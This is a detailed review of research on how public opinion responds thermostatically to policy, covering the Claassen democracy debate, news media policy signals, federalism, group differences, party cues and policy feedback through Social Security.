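Tai, Hu and Solt (2024), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, objected that Claassen had treated his estimates of support as exact. If a country had surveys only in 2005 and 2010, the figure for 2007 is an informed guess that could be well above or below the true level. They repeated his analysis using values drawn from the whole plausible range for each country and year, and also allowed for uncertainty in the ratings of democracy and corruption. The thermostatic effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and this remained true when they added about a third more survey data.

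Claassen's critics also found that he had used the wrong sample size for a Canadian survey and had coded a question in an Asian survey differently in two rounds. In a 2023 correction, Claassen reported that fixing these errors barely changed the result. A one-standard-deviation increase in democracy now lowered support by 0.061 standard deviations in the same year, instead of 0.058. He kept his conclusion, but the correction does not address the uncertainty in his estimates. Tai and colleagues also kept their conclusion after a 2024 correction that, among other changes, removed 19 surveys that had sampled too many people in cities.

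Hu, Tai and Solt then questioned how Claassen had sorted people into supporters and nonsupporters of democracy, in *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change*. Someone who calls democracy "fairly good" or refuses to answer could reasonably go in either group. They identified four ways of coding the answers and four ways of treating missing ones, then ran all 16 combinations.

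Claassen's own combination reproduced his estimate of the immediate effect. But when Hu and colleagues simulated support in the years after an increase in democracy, none of the 16 combinations showed a statistically significant decline. In 11 of them, support rose significantly within three decades, as the older theory predicts.

Support for democracy has therefore not been shown to respond thermostatically, but the reanalyses do not rule this out, because data this rough can hide a small effect. The two theories could also both be right, if people react against new rights at first and later come to value them. Ura's estimates of how the public responds to Supreme Court rulings follow this pattern.

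The dispute casts less doubt on the spending research. Claassen's questions are about whether democracy is desirable, which is closer to the preferred level (P*) than to relative preference (R), so the thermostatic model does not strictly predict that support will fall. Net support for defense spending comes directly from polls that used the same question, without a model to fill in missing years. Wlezien had to estimate dislike of the Soviet Union for 1978 by averaging the years on either side, but leaving that year out made almost no difference.

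Stimson's policy mood is more vulnerable because it is also an estimate based on incomplete polling. A study that treats each year's mood score as exact could overstate how certain its findings are.

### Are failures reported as often as successes?

Researchers have less reason to write about areas where opinion did not respond, and journals have less reason to publish those results. Wlezien named eleven spending areas that pollsters had asked about and analyzed six of them in full. He left out drug addiction and the condition of Black Americans because they did not neatly match any part of the budget, and crime, foreign aid and space partly because he had no good measure to stand in for the level of spending the public preferred.

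These are sensible reasons, but Wlezien mentioned the lack of a response on crime, foreign aid and space only briefly, while giving full tables for the areas in the main analysis. Neuner and colleagues also say plainly that some areas show no response. Coggins and colleagues reported 25 issues on which opinion moved away from the president's party and nine on which it did not.

Some failures have therefore been published, but we can't tell from them how many others were not. Andrea Campbell in 2012 and Erik Gahner Larsen in 2018 reviewed the broader research on how policies affect the public, and found inconclusive evidence that policy changes alter opinion. For a fairer count, researchers would test every policy area that has both a regular survey question and a matching budget. They would choose the timing and the proxy measures before looking at the results, then publish every result.

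### Which findings are most secure?

The evidence is strongest for the public's response to American defense spending. That response is large compared with the error in the polls, holds when researchers change the years and methods, and appears soon after Congress votes. The response to total social spending is smaller and harder to separate from the effect of economic growth, but researchers have found it in both the original data and a series more than twice as long.

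There is much less evidence for why some publics respond more than others, and the federalism explanation rests on a comparison of only three countries. Ura's finding that opinion later moves toward the Supreme Court's positions comes from 54 years of U.S. history. The studies of Dodd-Frank, *Dobbs* and the recent swing on immigration each cover one episode, so they cannot show how often the public responds in the same way.

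Claassen's main analysis used 2,300 combinations of country and year, far more than any of these, but its result is among the least secure. Many of those observations were estimates for years without a survey, and the effect was so small that reasonable changes in method could remove it.

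## How do people learn that policy has changed, and who changed it?

Americans respond to a new defense budget soon after Congress votes on it, so they must be hearing about the decision somewhere. Wlezien and Soroka (2022) argue in *Media Coverage Isn't as Bad as You Might Think* that much of this information comes from the news. The article summarizes their book, *Information and Democracy*, which tests the idea on about four decades of American coverage.

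For the thermostatic model to work, news coverage has to get the direction of spending roughly right, and enough people have to notice. Most critics expect more of journalists, and much research documents failures in the news, such as the attention it gives to violent crime.

### From sentences to a yearly signal

Soroka and Wlezien's "media policy signal" measures whether a year's news suggested that spending was going up or down. *Dictionaries, Supervised Learning, and Media Coverage of Public Policy* (Dun, Soroka and Wlezien, 2020) explains how they built the measure for defense spending. They collected stories published in 17 large American newspapers between 1980 and 2018 and used lists of words to pick out the relevant sentences.

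| Step | What was left |
|---|---|
| Stories about defense or national security | 2,171,189 stories |
| Sentences with a spending word, such as "budget" or "fund" | 1,775,008 sentences |
| Those that also have a direction word, such as "increase" or "slash" | 575,602 sentences |
| Those that also have a defense word, such as "navy" or "missile" | 206,426 sentences |

A sentence with more upward than downward words scores +1, one with more downward words scores −1, and the rest score 0. The signal is the sum of these scores over a fiscal year (October to September). If 3,000 sentences in a year scored +1 and 2,200 scored −1, the signal would be +800. The book applies the same method to welfare, health, education and the environment, and adds transcripts from six television networks.

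Word lists make mistakes, such as counting "The air force should cut the cost of its aircraft" as news of falling defense spending when nobody has cut anything. As a check, the researchers asked people to classify a sample of sentences and trained a machine-learning program on their answers. Soroka told the Niskanen Center that both methods misclassified many individual sentences but gave very similar yearly signals, with correlations above 0.8 in every policy area. Most of the errors seem to cancel out over tens of thousands of sentences.

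### How well does coverage follow the budget?

Neuner and colleagues compared a similar signal, taken from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, with defense appropriations from 1980 to 2015. The two pointed in the same direction in 29 of 36 years, so someone relying on the signal would have been wrong about the direction of the defense budget about one year in five. The correlation between the two was 0.56.

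There was plenty of coverage to learn from. Between them, the two newspapers published 233,645 articles about defense that mentioned spending, or about 18 a day. (Neuner and colleagues print this as a weekly average, but their totals fit only a daily one.)

In the book's larger collection, coverage also follows federal spending on welfare and health, but it follows spending on education and the environment poorly. The areas with accurate coverage are roughly the same ones where Americans respond to a program's own budget.

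| Area | Does coverage follow federal spending? | Do Americans respond to the area's own budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Yes | Yes |
| Welfare | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Yes | Unclear in the 2004 study, but Wlezien now says they do |
| Education | Poorly | No, only to overall domestic spending |
| Environment | Poorly | No, only to overall domestic spending |

We would expect this pattern if people learned about budgets from the news. But five areas are too few to rule out other explanations, such as salience.

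Coverage of education may also be more accurate than Soroka and Wlezien's measure suggests. They compare coverage with federal spending, but states and local districts pay for most American schooling. They would therefore score an accurate report of cuts to school budgets as inaccurate if the federal education budget was growing.

Accuracy also varies among news organizations. Soroka and Wlezien's *Just How Accurate Are American News Media?* (Social Science Research Council) ranks their coverage of defense, welfare and health spending combined, using data from 1995 onward. The *Houston Chronicle* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* did very well, while coverage in the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* and the Minneapolis *Star-Tribune* barely tracked changes in the budget. The *Washington Post* was more accurate than *USA Today*. On television, CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and NBC all scored fairly high,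 with no significant differences among them, and ABC scored much lower.

### Do people notice?

An accurate signal informs people only if they notice it. Neuner and colleagues gave about 1,350 Americans two newspaper articles each, drawn at random from a set of 37, and asked whether the articles said anything about changes in defense spending. Soroka (2017) reports in *The Importance and Variability of Public Responsiveness to Policy* that people had little trouble finding the information. That shows they can recognize it when a researcher asks them to look for it, which is easier than noticing it while reading the news on their own.

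The American National Election Studies have asked people whether they think defense spending has gone up or down. Soroka reports that their answers depend on both actual spending and the media signal. In their book chapter *Policy, the Media, and the Public*, Soroka and Wlezien (2022) compare the signal with opinion and conclude that news coverage is an important link between budgets and what people want.

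Wlezien told the Niskanen Center that he and his colleagues had expected people to update their preferences on each year's news, but people often seem to respond to what they have heard over several years. Someone who has heard about cuts for five years may therefore still want more spending after the first increase. This is hard to reconcile with the quick response to defense appropriations, but both findings could be right if a well-publicized decision changes some people's preferences at once and the rest respond later.

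### When coverage and policy disagree

If the news reports a spending increase that never happened, people who believe it should want less spending. In *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, Wlezien and Soroka (2023) tested whether coverage affects opinion separately from the budget, using American data on defense, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018. The General Social Survey measures opinion around March, and Congress usually settles the budget in the fall. News appears all year, so they split it into the first and second halves of each fiscal year to check whether coverage, opinion or the budget changed first.

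The table shows what predicted spring net support for spending, controlling for net support the year before. The first two columns use different units for budgets and news, so only the last column compares them fairly. It gives the effect of a typical-sized change in each, measured in standard deviations.

| | Estimate | Standard error | Effect of a typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise in appropriations | −8.09 | 2.72 | −0.18 |
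| A rise in the media signal, for a given change in appropriations | +1.27 | 0.66 | +0.13 |

The budget had a larger and more reliable effect than news coverage. When coverage suggested a larger increase in spending than the budget could explain, people wanted more spending, whereas we would expect them to want less if they had simply believed false news of an increase.

The likely reason is that the signal contains arguments as well as reports. "The navy needs more funding" counts as an upward sentence, but a reader it persuades will want a bigger navy. News of an actual increase reduces demand for more, but Wlezien and Soroka suggest that coverage arguing for an increase raises the public's preferred level, P*, which adds to demand.

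The effect of coverage could plausibly be due to chance, however, and it disappears when Wlezien and Soroka use news from closer to the time of the survey. They found stronger evidence that public opinion influences coverage. When Americans wanted more spending, the next year's coverage pointed to increases more often, perhaps because journalists report on polls and on politicians who follow them.

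Few people see the budget itself, so much of its estimated effect must reach them through news coverage. The budget still has an effect of its own even after controlling for the signal measured from newspapers, so either people also learn from television and other sources, or the signal misses part of what newspapers report, or both.

A cleaner test would use only years when the budget rose while the news reported cuts, or the reverse. For defense, the *Times* and *Post* data include only seven such years, too few to settle the question.

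### Controlled and filtered news

Government restrictions on the press can also make news misleading. Hiaeshutter-Rice, Soroka and Wlezien, in *Freedom of the Press and Public Responsiveness*, combined a survey of more than 30,000 people in 27 countries with figures on government spending and ratings of press freedom. Among countries with a freer press, people were less likely to want more welfare spending if their country already spent more on it. This relationship was weaker where governments restricted the press. Soroka says the same was true of health and pensions, but that ratings of general political freedom did not show the same effect as ratings of press freedom.

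This supports the idea that the response depends on accurate news, but the researchers compared countries at one point in time, so they could not see whether a public responds less after its government tightens control of the press. Countries with a free press also differ in wealth and how long they have had a welfare state.

Social media users also filter the news by passing on the stories that interest them. According to the Social Science Research Council article, the stories that news organizations post on Facebook give a fairly accurate picture of federal spending when every story counts equally. When Soroka and Wlezien gave more weight to stories with more likes and reposts, the picture became very inaccurate. The analysis does not show what Facebook users believed about spending, and many of them would have had other sources of news.

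### Why several governments blur the signal

People who know that policy has changed can want less of it without knowing who changed it. But they need to know who changed it when a pollster asks what one particular government should do, or when they want to hold the right politicians responsible.

Suppose a federal government and a province both fund welfare, and the federal government raises its share just as the province cuts its own.

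| Spending per person | Federal | Provincial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | $1,800 | $600 | $2,400 |
| This year | $1,900 | $500 | $2,400 |

A pollster now asks whether the *federal* government should spend more on welfare. People who follow the federal budget will be a little less likely to say yes. People who judge by what recipients get will see no change. People who heard only about the provincial cut, and don't know which government made it, may want the federal government to spend more. The poll result may therefore hardly change, even though the federal government has increased its spending by $100 a person.

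Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, distinguish federations in which governments share policies from those in which each government has sole control of certain policies. If only the national government runs the army and only the provinces run the schools, people can tell who is responsible for each. This is harder to tell when governments share a policy, especially when one sends money to another, because the government that spends the money is then not the one that raised it.

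Political scientists call this problem clarity of responsibility. They first studied it in elections, where G. Bingham Powell, Guy Whitten and others found that voters are better at rewarding or punishing a government for the economy when it is clear who was in charge. Coalitions and minority governments make it harder to tell who was in charge.

### Seventeen countries

The 2012 study tested whether divided government weakens the thermostatic response. It used the International Social Survey Program, which asked people in 1985, 1990, 1996 and 2006 whether they favored cuts in government spending. Wlezien and Soroka scored the answers from −100 (strongly in favor of cuts) to +100 (strongly against), then compared each country's average with government spending as a share of national income. As stand-ins for P*, they used the unemployment rate and answers to questions about what government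 should be responsible for, such as health care and jobs.

Each extra percentage point of national income that governments spent lowered support for spending by 0.75 points on average. This estimate comes from 38 observations from 17 countries, with one observation per country per survey year.

They then allowed the response to vary with fiscal decentralization, the share of all government revenue that state and local governments raise for themselves. The estimated effect of spending became:

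```
effect of spending = −3.169 + 0.094 × decentralization (%)
```

| Decentralization | Example | Effect on support of 1 point more spending |
|---|---|---|
| Low (9%) | Ireland | −2.33 |
| Medium (13%) | France | −1.95 |
| High (32%) | Norway | −0.17, indistinguishable from zero |

The public's response nearly vanishes in decentralized countries. But these estimates rest on only 31 observations from 13 countries, because the measure of decentralization did not cover the other four. The equation also assumes that the response weakens at a constant rate as decentralization rises. Beyond about 34% decentralization, it implies that higher spending makes people want even more, which may only mean that the relationship isn't linear.

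A further weakness is that more than three quarters of the variation in spending was between countries rather than over time. The study therefore mostly shows that people in high-spending countries want less additional spending than people in low-spending ones, rather than how opinion within a country responds when spending changes. When Wlezien and Soroka looked at changes between 1996 and 2006 in 15 countries, support tended to fall where spending rose, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance (a correlation of −0.35).

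Wlezien and Soroka themselves think the study exaggerates the effect of federalism. It implies that people in highly decentralized countries such as Canada and the United States should hardly respond, yet yearly data from both countries show that they do. The study also classifies Norway, which is not a federation, as decentralized because its local governments raise much of their own revenue. We therefore learn more from the study about who collects taxes than about federal constitutions.

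The political scientist Anne Rasmussen, however, studied specific policy issues in 31 European democracies and found very little evidence that dividing power between levels of government changes the link between opinion and policy. She measured whether policy matched what the public wanted. A country could do well on that measure even if its people never noticed a change in policy, so her result doesn't directly contradict Wlezien and Soroka's.

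### Canadian welfare

Evidence of this confusion comes from Canada, where the pollster Environics asked specifically whether the *federal* government was spending too much or too little on welfare. Wlezien and Soroka (2011), in *Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy*, compared the answers with federal and provincial spending and found that opinion responded equally to both.

*Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy* (Wlezien and Soroka 2010), the conference version, gives the figures for 1988 to 2003. It uses one method for the country as a whole and another for the four largest provinces separately.

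| Effect of $100 more per person on net support for *federal* welfare spending | Federal spending | Provincial spending |
|---|---|---|
| Canada as a whole (16 years) | −2.0 | −9.2 |
| Four largest provinces (64 province-years) | −2.0 | −3.1 |

A dollar of provincial welfare spending had at least as much effect as a federal dollar. If Canadians had distinguished between the two governments' spending, it should have had only about half as much, because about half of the money the provinces spent on welfare came from the federal government.

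"Equally" overstates what the provincial results show. The estimate for provincial spending is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about twice as large as −3.1. The data therefore can't establish whether the provincial and federal effects differ. Responses also varied by province, and opinion in Alberta did not respond to either government.

Wlezien and Soroka believe that people were confused about which government was doing what, but they consider two other explanations. Canadians may have wanted the federal government to make up for what their province didn't provide, or they may have taken "federal government" to mean government in general. In both cases their answers would be sensible, because a provincial dollar helps a family on welfare as much as a federal one.

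They argue that people are confused because Americans and Canadians respond less to federal spending in policy areas where power is more divided between governments. They say we would not expect this if people simply added the two budgets together. Other research on Canada supports them. Matthew Mendelsohn and Fred Cutler found that in several important areas, the largest group of Canadians could not say which government was responsible. Some of those who did answer seemed to blame whichever government they disliked. But researchers in both countries have found that people's ideas about which government does what are broadly sensible, and that voters tend to judge each government on its main responsibilities.

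How politicians should respond to the polls depends on which explanation is right. If people are adding up what they get from every government, those who ask for more federal welfare spending do want more welfare spending overall, and the governments have to agree on who will provide it. If people are confused about which government made a cut, a federal government that follows the polls may be making up for a cut that another government made.

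### American states

Americans appear to respond to state spending, although state governments might seem even less visible than the federal government because national news dominates television. Pacheco (2013), in *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States*, found that when a state spent more on education or welfare, its residents wanted less additional spending. This held even after she controlled for federal spending, though the response depended on how salient the issue was.

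The result for education contrasts with national studies, which find no clear response to the federal education budget. States pay for far more schooling than the federal government does, so people may follow state spending more closely. If so, some of the weak responses to federal budgets occur because most of the money comes from elsewhere, and people are less confused than those responses suggest.

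Pacheco also found that states with highly professional legislatures adjusted spending to the opinions of their own residents, while legislators in other states followed the national mood. Professional legislatures presumably have better means of finding out what residents want.

### Agencies, courts, the European Union and contractors

Elected governments also hand decisions to bodies that voters do not choose. A legislature that hands a policy to one agency may leave a single decision-maker, whose decisions people can follow if journalists report them. This differs from federalism, which makes policy changes harder to follow by adding more governments that act on the same policy.

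In British asylum policy, for example, officials decide individual applications, yet Jennings found that public opinion responded to their decisions. But asylum gets unusually heavy news coverage, and a government minister answers for the results. Most agencies make rules that few newspapers mention. The most direct test would compare how the public responds to the same policy before and after a legislature hands it to an agency, but researchers do not seem to have done this.

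It is usually clear who made a court decision, since a ruling has a date and a named court. Whether people hear about it is less certain. In Ura's study, only front-page Supreme Court rulings reliably moved the public mood. This may be because newspapers put the most important rulings on the front page, but the result fits the evidence that people respond to what the news covers.

In the European Union, national ministers and EU institutions make many decisions together, so it is especially hard to tell who is responsible. Even so, Wlezien and Soroka cite a 1997 study by Mark Franklin and Wlezien of preferences for European unification as evidence of a thermostatic response. People can think unification has gone far enough without knowing whether their own government or the EU took the latest step, though they would find it harder to decide whom to vote against.

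A government can hire contractors to provide a service without changing what it spends. If a city pays a company to run its care homes for the same price as before, a media signal based on words about spending may not pick up the change. People did respond to contracting in the Swedish experiments on private welfare providers, but the researchers had told them about it first.

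## Do all groups respond alike, and has party loyalty weakened the response?

People differ in how closely they follow the news and in which politicians they trust, so a national response to a policy change could come from only part of the public. In *The Rational Public*, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared Americans who differed in income, education and other characteristics, and found that groups with quite different opinions generally shifted in the same direction at the same time. Political scientists call such groups parallel publics. Baldassarri and Bearman (2007) describe the exceptions as a small set of "takeoff issues".

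These invented figures show how two income groups can disagree about welfare spending and still move together:

| Net support for welfare spending | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-income group | +40 | +25 | +35 |
| Higher-income group | +10 | −5 | +5 |

The groups are always 30 points apart, but both fall by 15 points and then rise by 10. A politician who tracked changes in either group would see opinion moving in the same direction. The disagreement still matters, because in year 2 the lower-income group wants more spending on balance, while the higher-income group leans slightly toward cuts.

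### Income and education

Enns and Wlezien, in *Group Opinion and the Study of Representation*, compared the richest, middle and poorest thirds of Americans from 1973 to 2008. On defense, education, health, the environment and crime, net support for spending differed by about 5 points on average between the richest and poorest thirds. On welfare the difference was more than 30 points, with the middle third closer to the richest. Soroka and Wlezien reported a similar pattern in 2008. Even on welfare, support in the three groups largely rose and fell together.

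The policy mood of different income groups also moved mostly together. When Enns and Wlezien calculated it separately for three such groups from 1956 to 2006, shared movement accounted for 84.3% of the variation in the groups' scores, and differences between the groups accounted for 12.3%.

Groups' opinions on taxes moved less in parallel, as the thermostatic model would predict when policy affects groups differently. The survey asked people about their own federal income tax, and tax rates did not change equally for everyone. High earners' taxes rose in the 1990s and fell in the 1980s and 2000s.

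Racial policy is a clearer exception. Between 1962 and 2006, white Americans became more liberal on issues such as school integration and affirmative action, while Black Americans became less liberal but remained far more liberal than whites. The shift among Black Americans could be thermostatic if government action had met some of their demands, but Enns and Wlezien did not test this.

Education is a better guide than income to who follows politics. In *Policy Mood and Political Sophistication*, Enns and Kellstedt used 31 questions from the General Social Survey to estimate mood among better and less informed Americans from 1972 to 2004. The survey rarely tested political knowledge, so they grouped people by education and by their scores on a ten-item vocabulary test. Education seems to be a reasonable substitute for political knowledge. In a different survey that measured it, mood among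 the least educated correlated at 0.87 with mood among the least informed.

| Groups compared | Correlation, grouped by education | Correlation, grouped by vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Middle and high | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Low and middle | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Low and high | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Mood among people without a high school diploma had a correlation of 0.58 with mood among college graduates. That is too high for a group whose members all answer at random, but it means the two groups shared only about a third of their variation in mood. People without a diploma also drifted in a liberal direction over the period. They became rarer during that time, so some of the drift may have come from changes in who belonged to the group.

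A few well-informed people in the least educated group could produce this pattern even if everyone else in it guessed. To check, Enns and Kellstedt looked at people with less and less schooling. Mood among those who had not finished ninth grade correlated at 0.94 with mood among everyone without a diploma. The correlations dropped sharply only for the 1.9% of respondents who had not finished sixth grade.

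This check is weaker than it looks because the groups overlap. People who had not finished ninth grade were about two fifths of everyone without a diploma, so the two series would have looked similar anyway. The drop among the least educated may also be sampling error, since 1.9% of a 1,500-person survey is fewer than 30 people.

### Whose demands do the polls record?

If only well-informed people responded to policy, any resulting shift in national polls would come from them alone. Suppose 30% of the public follows the news, and after a spending increase, net support for more spending falls by 20 points in that group but does not change among the other 70%. National net support then falls by 6 points. A government that trims the budget in response is following the 30%, whose preferences may differ from everyone else's.

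Parallel movement in mood does not rule this out, because mood also changes for reasons other than policy. Enns and Kellstedt think groups move together largely because of the economy, which is much harder to miss than a change in the welfare budget. They mention a railroad traveler, "Steamtrain" Maury Graham, who claimed to judge the economy by the length of the cigarette butts on the sidewalk. In the thermostatic model, economic news changes people's preferred level of policy, P*, whether or not they noticed what the government did.

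Comparing how each group responds to the budget gives better evidence. Wlezien found that people at every level of education respond to defense appropriations, so the signal on defense comes from a broad section of the public. The weaker signal on social spending comes disproportionately from people with more education. Wlezien mentions this in a footnote without giving the estimates for each group, so the size of the imbalance is unclear.

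### Income groups in Europe

Income groups' opinions seem to move together less closely in Europe than in the United States. Romero-Vidal (2021), working with Van Hauwaert, combined 346 series of survey questions about redistribution from seven European countries, mostly covering 1980 to 2017. Within each country, the correlation between income groups' opinions averaged 0.60.

Countries varied widely around the average. In Britain and Sweden the income groups moved closely together, while in Switzerland they moved together very little. Noisy data can make groups seem to move together less than they do, and Switzerland had fewer than half as many survey results as Britain. But Norway had even fewer, and its groups still moved together more than Switzerland's, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

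Although rich and poor moved less in parallel, the gap between them widened and narrowed in cycles, with little or no long-term trend in any of the seven countries. *Parallel publics?* similarly found that European income, education and ideological groups did not shift differently on redistribution over a shorter period, from 2006 to 2012. That period included the Great Recession, and earlier research had suggested that hard times drive groups apart.

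Groups can also respond to different things. In *Going beyond inequality*, Romero-Vidal and Van Hauwaert (2025) found that lower-income Europeans became more supportive of redistribution as inequality rose, while middle- and higher-income groups reacted more to the government's ideology. Van Hauwaert and colleagues cite this among recent findings that people react against the governing party. If they are right, that reaction comes mainly from better-off people, even though poorer people generally have more at stake in redistribution.

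### How party loyalty could shrink the signal

Party divides people differently from income or education, because party leaders publicly take sides on policy. A partisan cue, such as the news that a Democrat supports a bill, lets people judge the bill without knowing much about it.

Suppose a Democratic government expands a program, and net support for further spending falls by 20 points among people who judge the expansion for themselves. Democrats and Republicans each make up 40% of the public, and the other 20% are independents, who judge for themselves. The table shows three ways the parties' supporters might react.

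| Change in net support | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties' supporters respond to the policy | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Only the opposition's supporters respond | 0 | −20 | −20 | −12 |
| The government's supporters follow their leaders and want more | +20 | −20 | −20 | −4 |

When Democrats follow their leaders, the national figure barely moves, even though opinion has shifted against further spending among 60% of the public. The parties also move 40 points further apart. A government that looked only at the national figure would see little reason to change course.

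In the model's terms, loyal supporters' preferred level rises along with policy. If it rises by as much as policy does, their answers stay the same. If it rises by more, they want more of the policy than they did before the government acted.

Party loyalty can also strengthen the response, because the opposition's leaders give cues too. If their attacks on the program doubled the Republican shift to −40, national net support would fall by 12 points even with Democrats moving the other way. But if 90% of Republicans already say the government spends too much, few are left to persuade.

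### Do supporters follow their leaders?

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), using the fact that Donald Trump had supported both liberal and conservative policies. They told some Americans that Trump backed a liberal position and others that he backed a conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to move toward whichever position they were told he held.

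The experiment is good evidence that some voters will follow a leader in either direction. It is weaker evidence about thermostatic opinion, because respondents learned what Trump supported, not that policy had changed. In a real political fight, they would also have heard from his critics.

Evidence from Denmark comes closer to ordinary politics. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard interviewed the same Danes five times around two sudden party reversals on major welfare issues. Supporters immediately moved substantially toward their party's new position, even when it contradicted their earlier views. Because they were the same people throughout, the change could not have come from dissatisfied supporters leaving the party and dropping out of the comparison.

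*Partisan cueing and preferences for fiscal integration in the European Union* (2025) reports an experiment in five countries that used real party positions on joint European debt. Cues from parties that respondents opposed affected their preferences, as did cues from their own parties.

News about a policy may divide people less than party cues do. Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people with different politics tend to change their minds in the same direction and by similar amounts when they receive the same persuasive information. For example, a newspaper opinion piece in favor of a flat tax increased support for the tax among both Democrats and Republicans. People might therefore react alike to the news that spending has risen, but differently to the news that a particular president raised it. Since most political coverage gives both facts together, it is hard to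 tell which one people are responding to.

A leader's popularity may also matter. Romero-Vidal cites research by Armen Hakhverdian suggesting that popular governments can move public opinion toward their policies, while unpopular ones move it away. If so, a new government with high approval could face little resistance to a large change, and more resistance to a smaller one after its approval had fallen.

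### Do the parties' supporters still move together?

Opinion in the two parties would regularly move in opposite directions if loyal supporters always canceled out the response. Romero-Vidal cites a 2012 study of Democrats' and Republicans' moods, by Joseph Daniel Ura and Christopher Ellis, as part of the evidence that they move in parallel. But in Enns and Wlezien's figures, which run to 2006, opinion among the two parties' supporters moved apart during the 1990s and stayed apart under George W. Bush.

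These findings can both be right, because opinion in two groups can rise and fall together while the gap between them grows. Some of that growth may occur without anyone changing their mind about policy. When a conservative Democrat stops identifying as a Democrat, the average opinion of the remaining Democrats becomes more liberal.

Supporters of the president's party can join in a thermostatic response, as they did on immigration under Joe Biden. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* reports that both parties' supporters moved to the right on immigration after 2021, when Biden became president, although Republicans moved further. It attributes the shift partly to agreement among leaders of both parties that the border needed more security. Democrats who changed their minds were therefore not necessarily defying their leaders, and the episode does not show what they would have done if Biden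 had firmly opposed tighter controls.

The share of Republicans wanting less immigration fell sharply after Trump returned to office, which suggests that party loyalty and a thermostatic response can work together. If these Republicans stopped asking for further cuts because they trusted him to act, loyalty sped up their response, and they may have responded before policy had changed enough to justify it.

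### Has polarization weakened the response?

Polarization could either strengthen or weaken the thermostatic response. If Atkinson and colleagues are right that the response depends on the parties offering different policies, the public should respond on more issues as the parties move apart on more of them. Democracy Fund suggests this may be happening with race and immigration, where attitudes now seem to shift against the president's party.

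But the response also depends on voters who are willing to switch. In the example from Coggins and colleagues, the third of voters between the two parties produced the entire swing. If polarization left only a fifth of voters in between, the swing would shrink from 33 points to 20. But if the parties moved apart while voters stayed where they were, more voters would be between them and the swing would grow.

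In the most useful recent test, Van Hauwaert and colleagues controlled for the president's party and found that Americans' response to total social spending largely remained. They infer that people have come to rely more on partisan cues, because only newer research finds that the president's party has an effect.

Their estimate is an average for 1976 to 2019, so it cannot show whether the response to spending has weakened. A strong response in the 1980s and a weak one in the 2010s could produce the same figure as a moderate response throughout. Comparing the two periods would be difficult because the General Social Survey has asked about spending only every other year since 1994, which leaves about a dozen surveys from the more polarized period. The estimate also covers the public as a whole, so it cannot show whether one party's supporters are canceling out the other's.

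There is good evidence that the American response now depends more on who governs, but no clear evidence that people respond less to what the government does. The experiments on party cues show how loyalty could weaken the response to policy, but not that it has done so across the country, where independents and the opposition's supporters also react.

Researchers could separate responses to the budget from responses to the president's party by studying presidents who act against their party's reputation. If a Republican president greatly increases social spending, people who respond to the budget should want less of it, while people who respond only to the president's party should want more. Researchers could then compare how Democrats, Republicans and independents react. The emergency aid that began under Trump in 2020 was such a case, but Van Hauwaert and colleagues' data end in 2019.

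## When does a policy build its own support instead?

The thermostatic model doesn't explain where the public's preferred level of policy, P*, comes from. Many scholars of the welfare state think policy helps to shape that preference. On their view, a new pension or health program changes what people want, so a public that was lukewarm about creating it will fight to keep it.

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, described the main ways a policy can build its own support. Programs distribute money and other resources, which give recipients something to defend and organizations a reason to form. They also affect how people understand their own interests and whom they credit or blame. Political scientists call the result self-reinforcing policy feedback. If this were the rule, public demand for more policy would not fall as policy grew, and the public would not push back against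 further growth.

### How Social Security gained its defenders

Social Security, the American public pension, is the standard example. Congress created it in 1935, and at first it paid small sums to a fraction of retired people. Older Americans were then the least politically active age group. By the 1970s the program reached nearly all of them and paid enough to keep most out of poverty.

Andrea Campbell, in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* (2012), describes three changes that followed. Older people were more able to take part in politics because they had free time, a steady income and, after Medicare began in 1965, better health. They also had a reason to take part, since their living standards plainly depended on what Congress did. Finally, they became a political group. Before Social Security, most people kept working in old age and had little in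 common politically. Once the government paid benefits by age, parties and lobbyists could appeal to older people as a distinct set of voters.

The lobbying group AARP grew partly out of gaps in public policy. Pierson recounts that AARP sold health insurance to older people before Medicare existed, and afterward sold policies covering what Medicare left out. People joined for the insurance, which gave AARP a large membership to lobby with.

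In 1981, the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees and delaying cost-of-living increases. Older Americans sent Congress a surge of letters, and the administration soon dropped the proposals. Only a year earlier, the public's policy mood had reached one of its most conservative points.

The rise in older people's political activity between 1935 and 1981 is by itself weak evidence that Social Security caused it, because much else changed in America over that period. Comparing richer and poorer retirees gives better evidence. Political activity normally rises with income, but *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell 2002) found the reverse where Social Security was concerned. Poorer retirees were more likely than richer ones to write to officials about the program, which in 1992 provided more than 80%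 of the income of the poorest two fifths of older Americans and 18% of the income of the richest fifth. General civic habits cannot easily explain this, because affluent retirees are more active on other issues.

The survey asked about letters of complaint about Social Security payments, though, and some of the letter writers must have been trying to fix a problem with their own check. They had a stake in the program but weren't necessarily defending it against cuts.

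### The same story in the model's terms

Suppose the public's preferred level of policy, P*, is 100 and policy stands at 80, so relative preference, R, is 20. The government then expands the program to 90. The new value of R depends on how the expansion affects P*.

| Effect of the expansion on P* | New P* | R after the expansion | R if the government later cuts back to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dislike the program in practice | 85 | −5 | 5 |
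| No effect | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| P* rises as much as policy | 110 | 20 | 30 |
| P* rises more than policy | 115 | 25 | 35 |

The second row is the ordinary thermostatic response. In the third, R stays at 20, so the polls do not change until the government tries to undo the expansion. Going back to 80 now leaves a gap of 30, although the public lived with a gap of 20 at the same level of policy before. (This assumes that P* doesn't fall back once the cut is made.)

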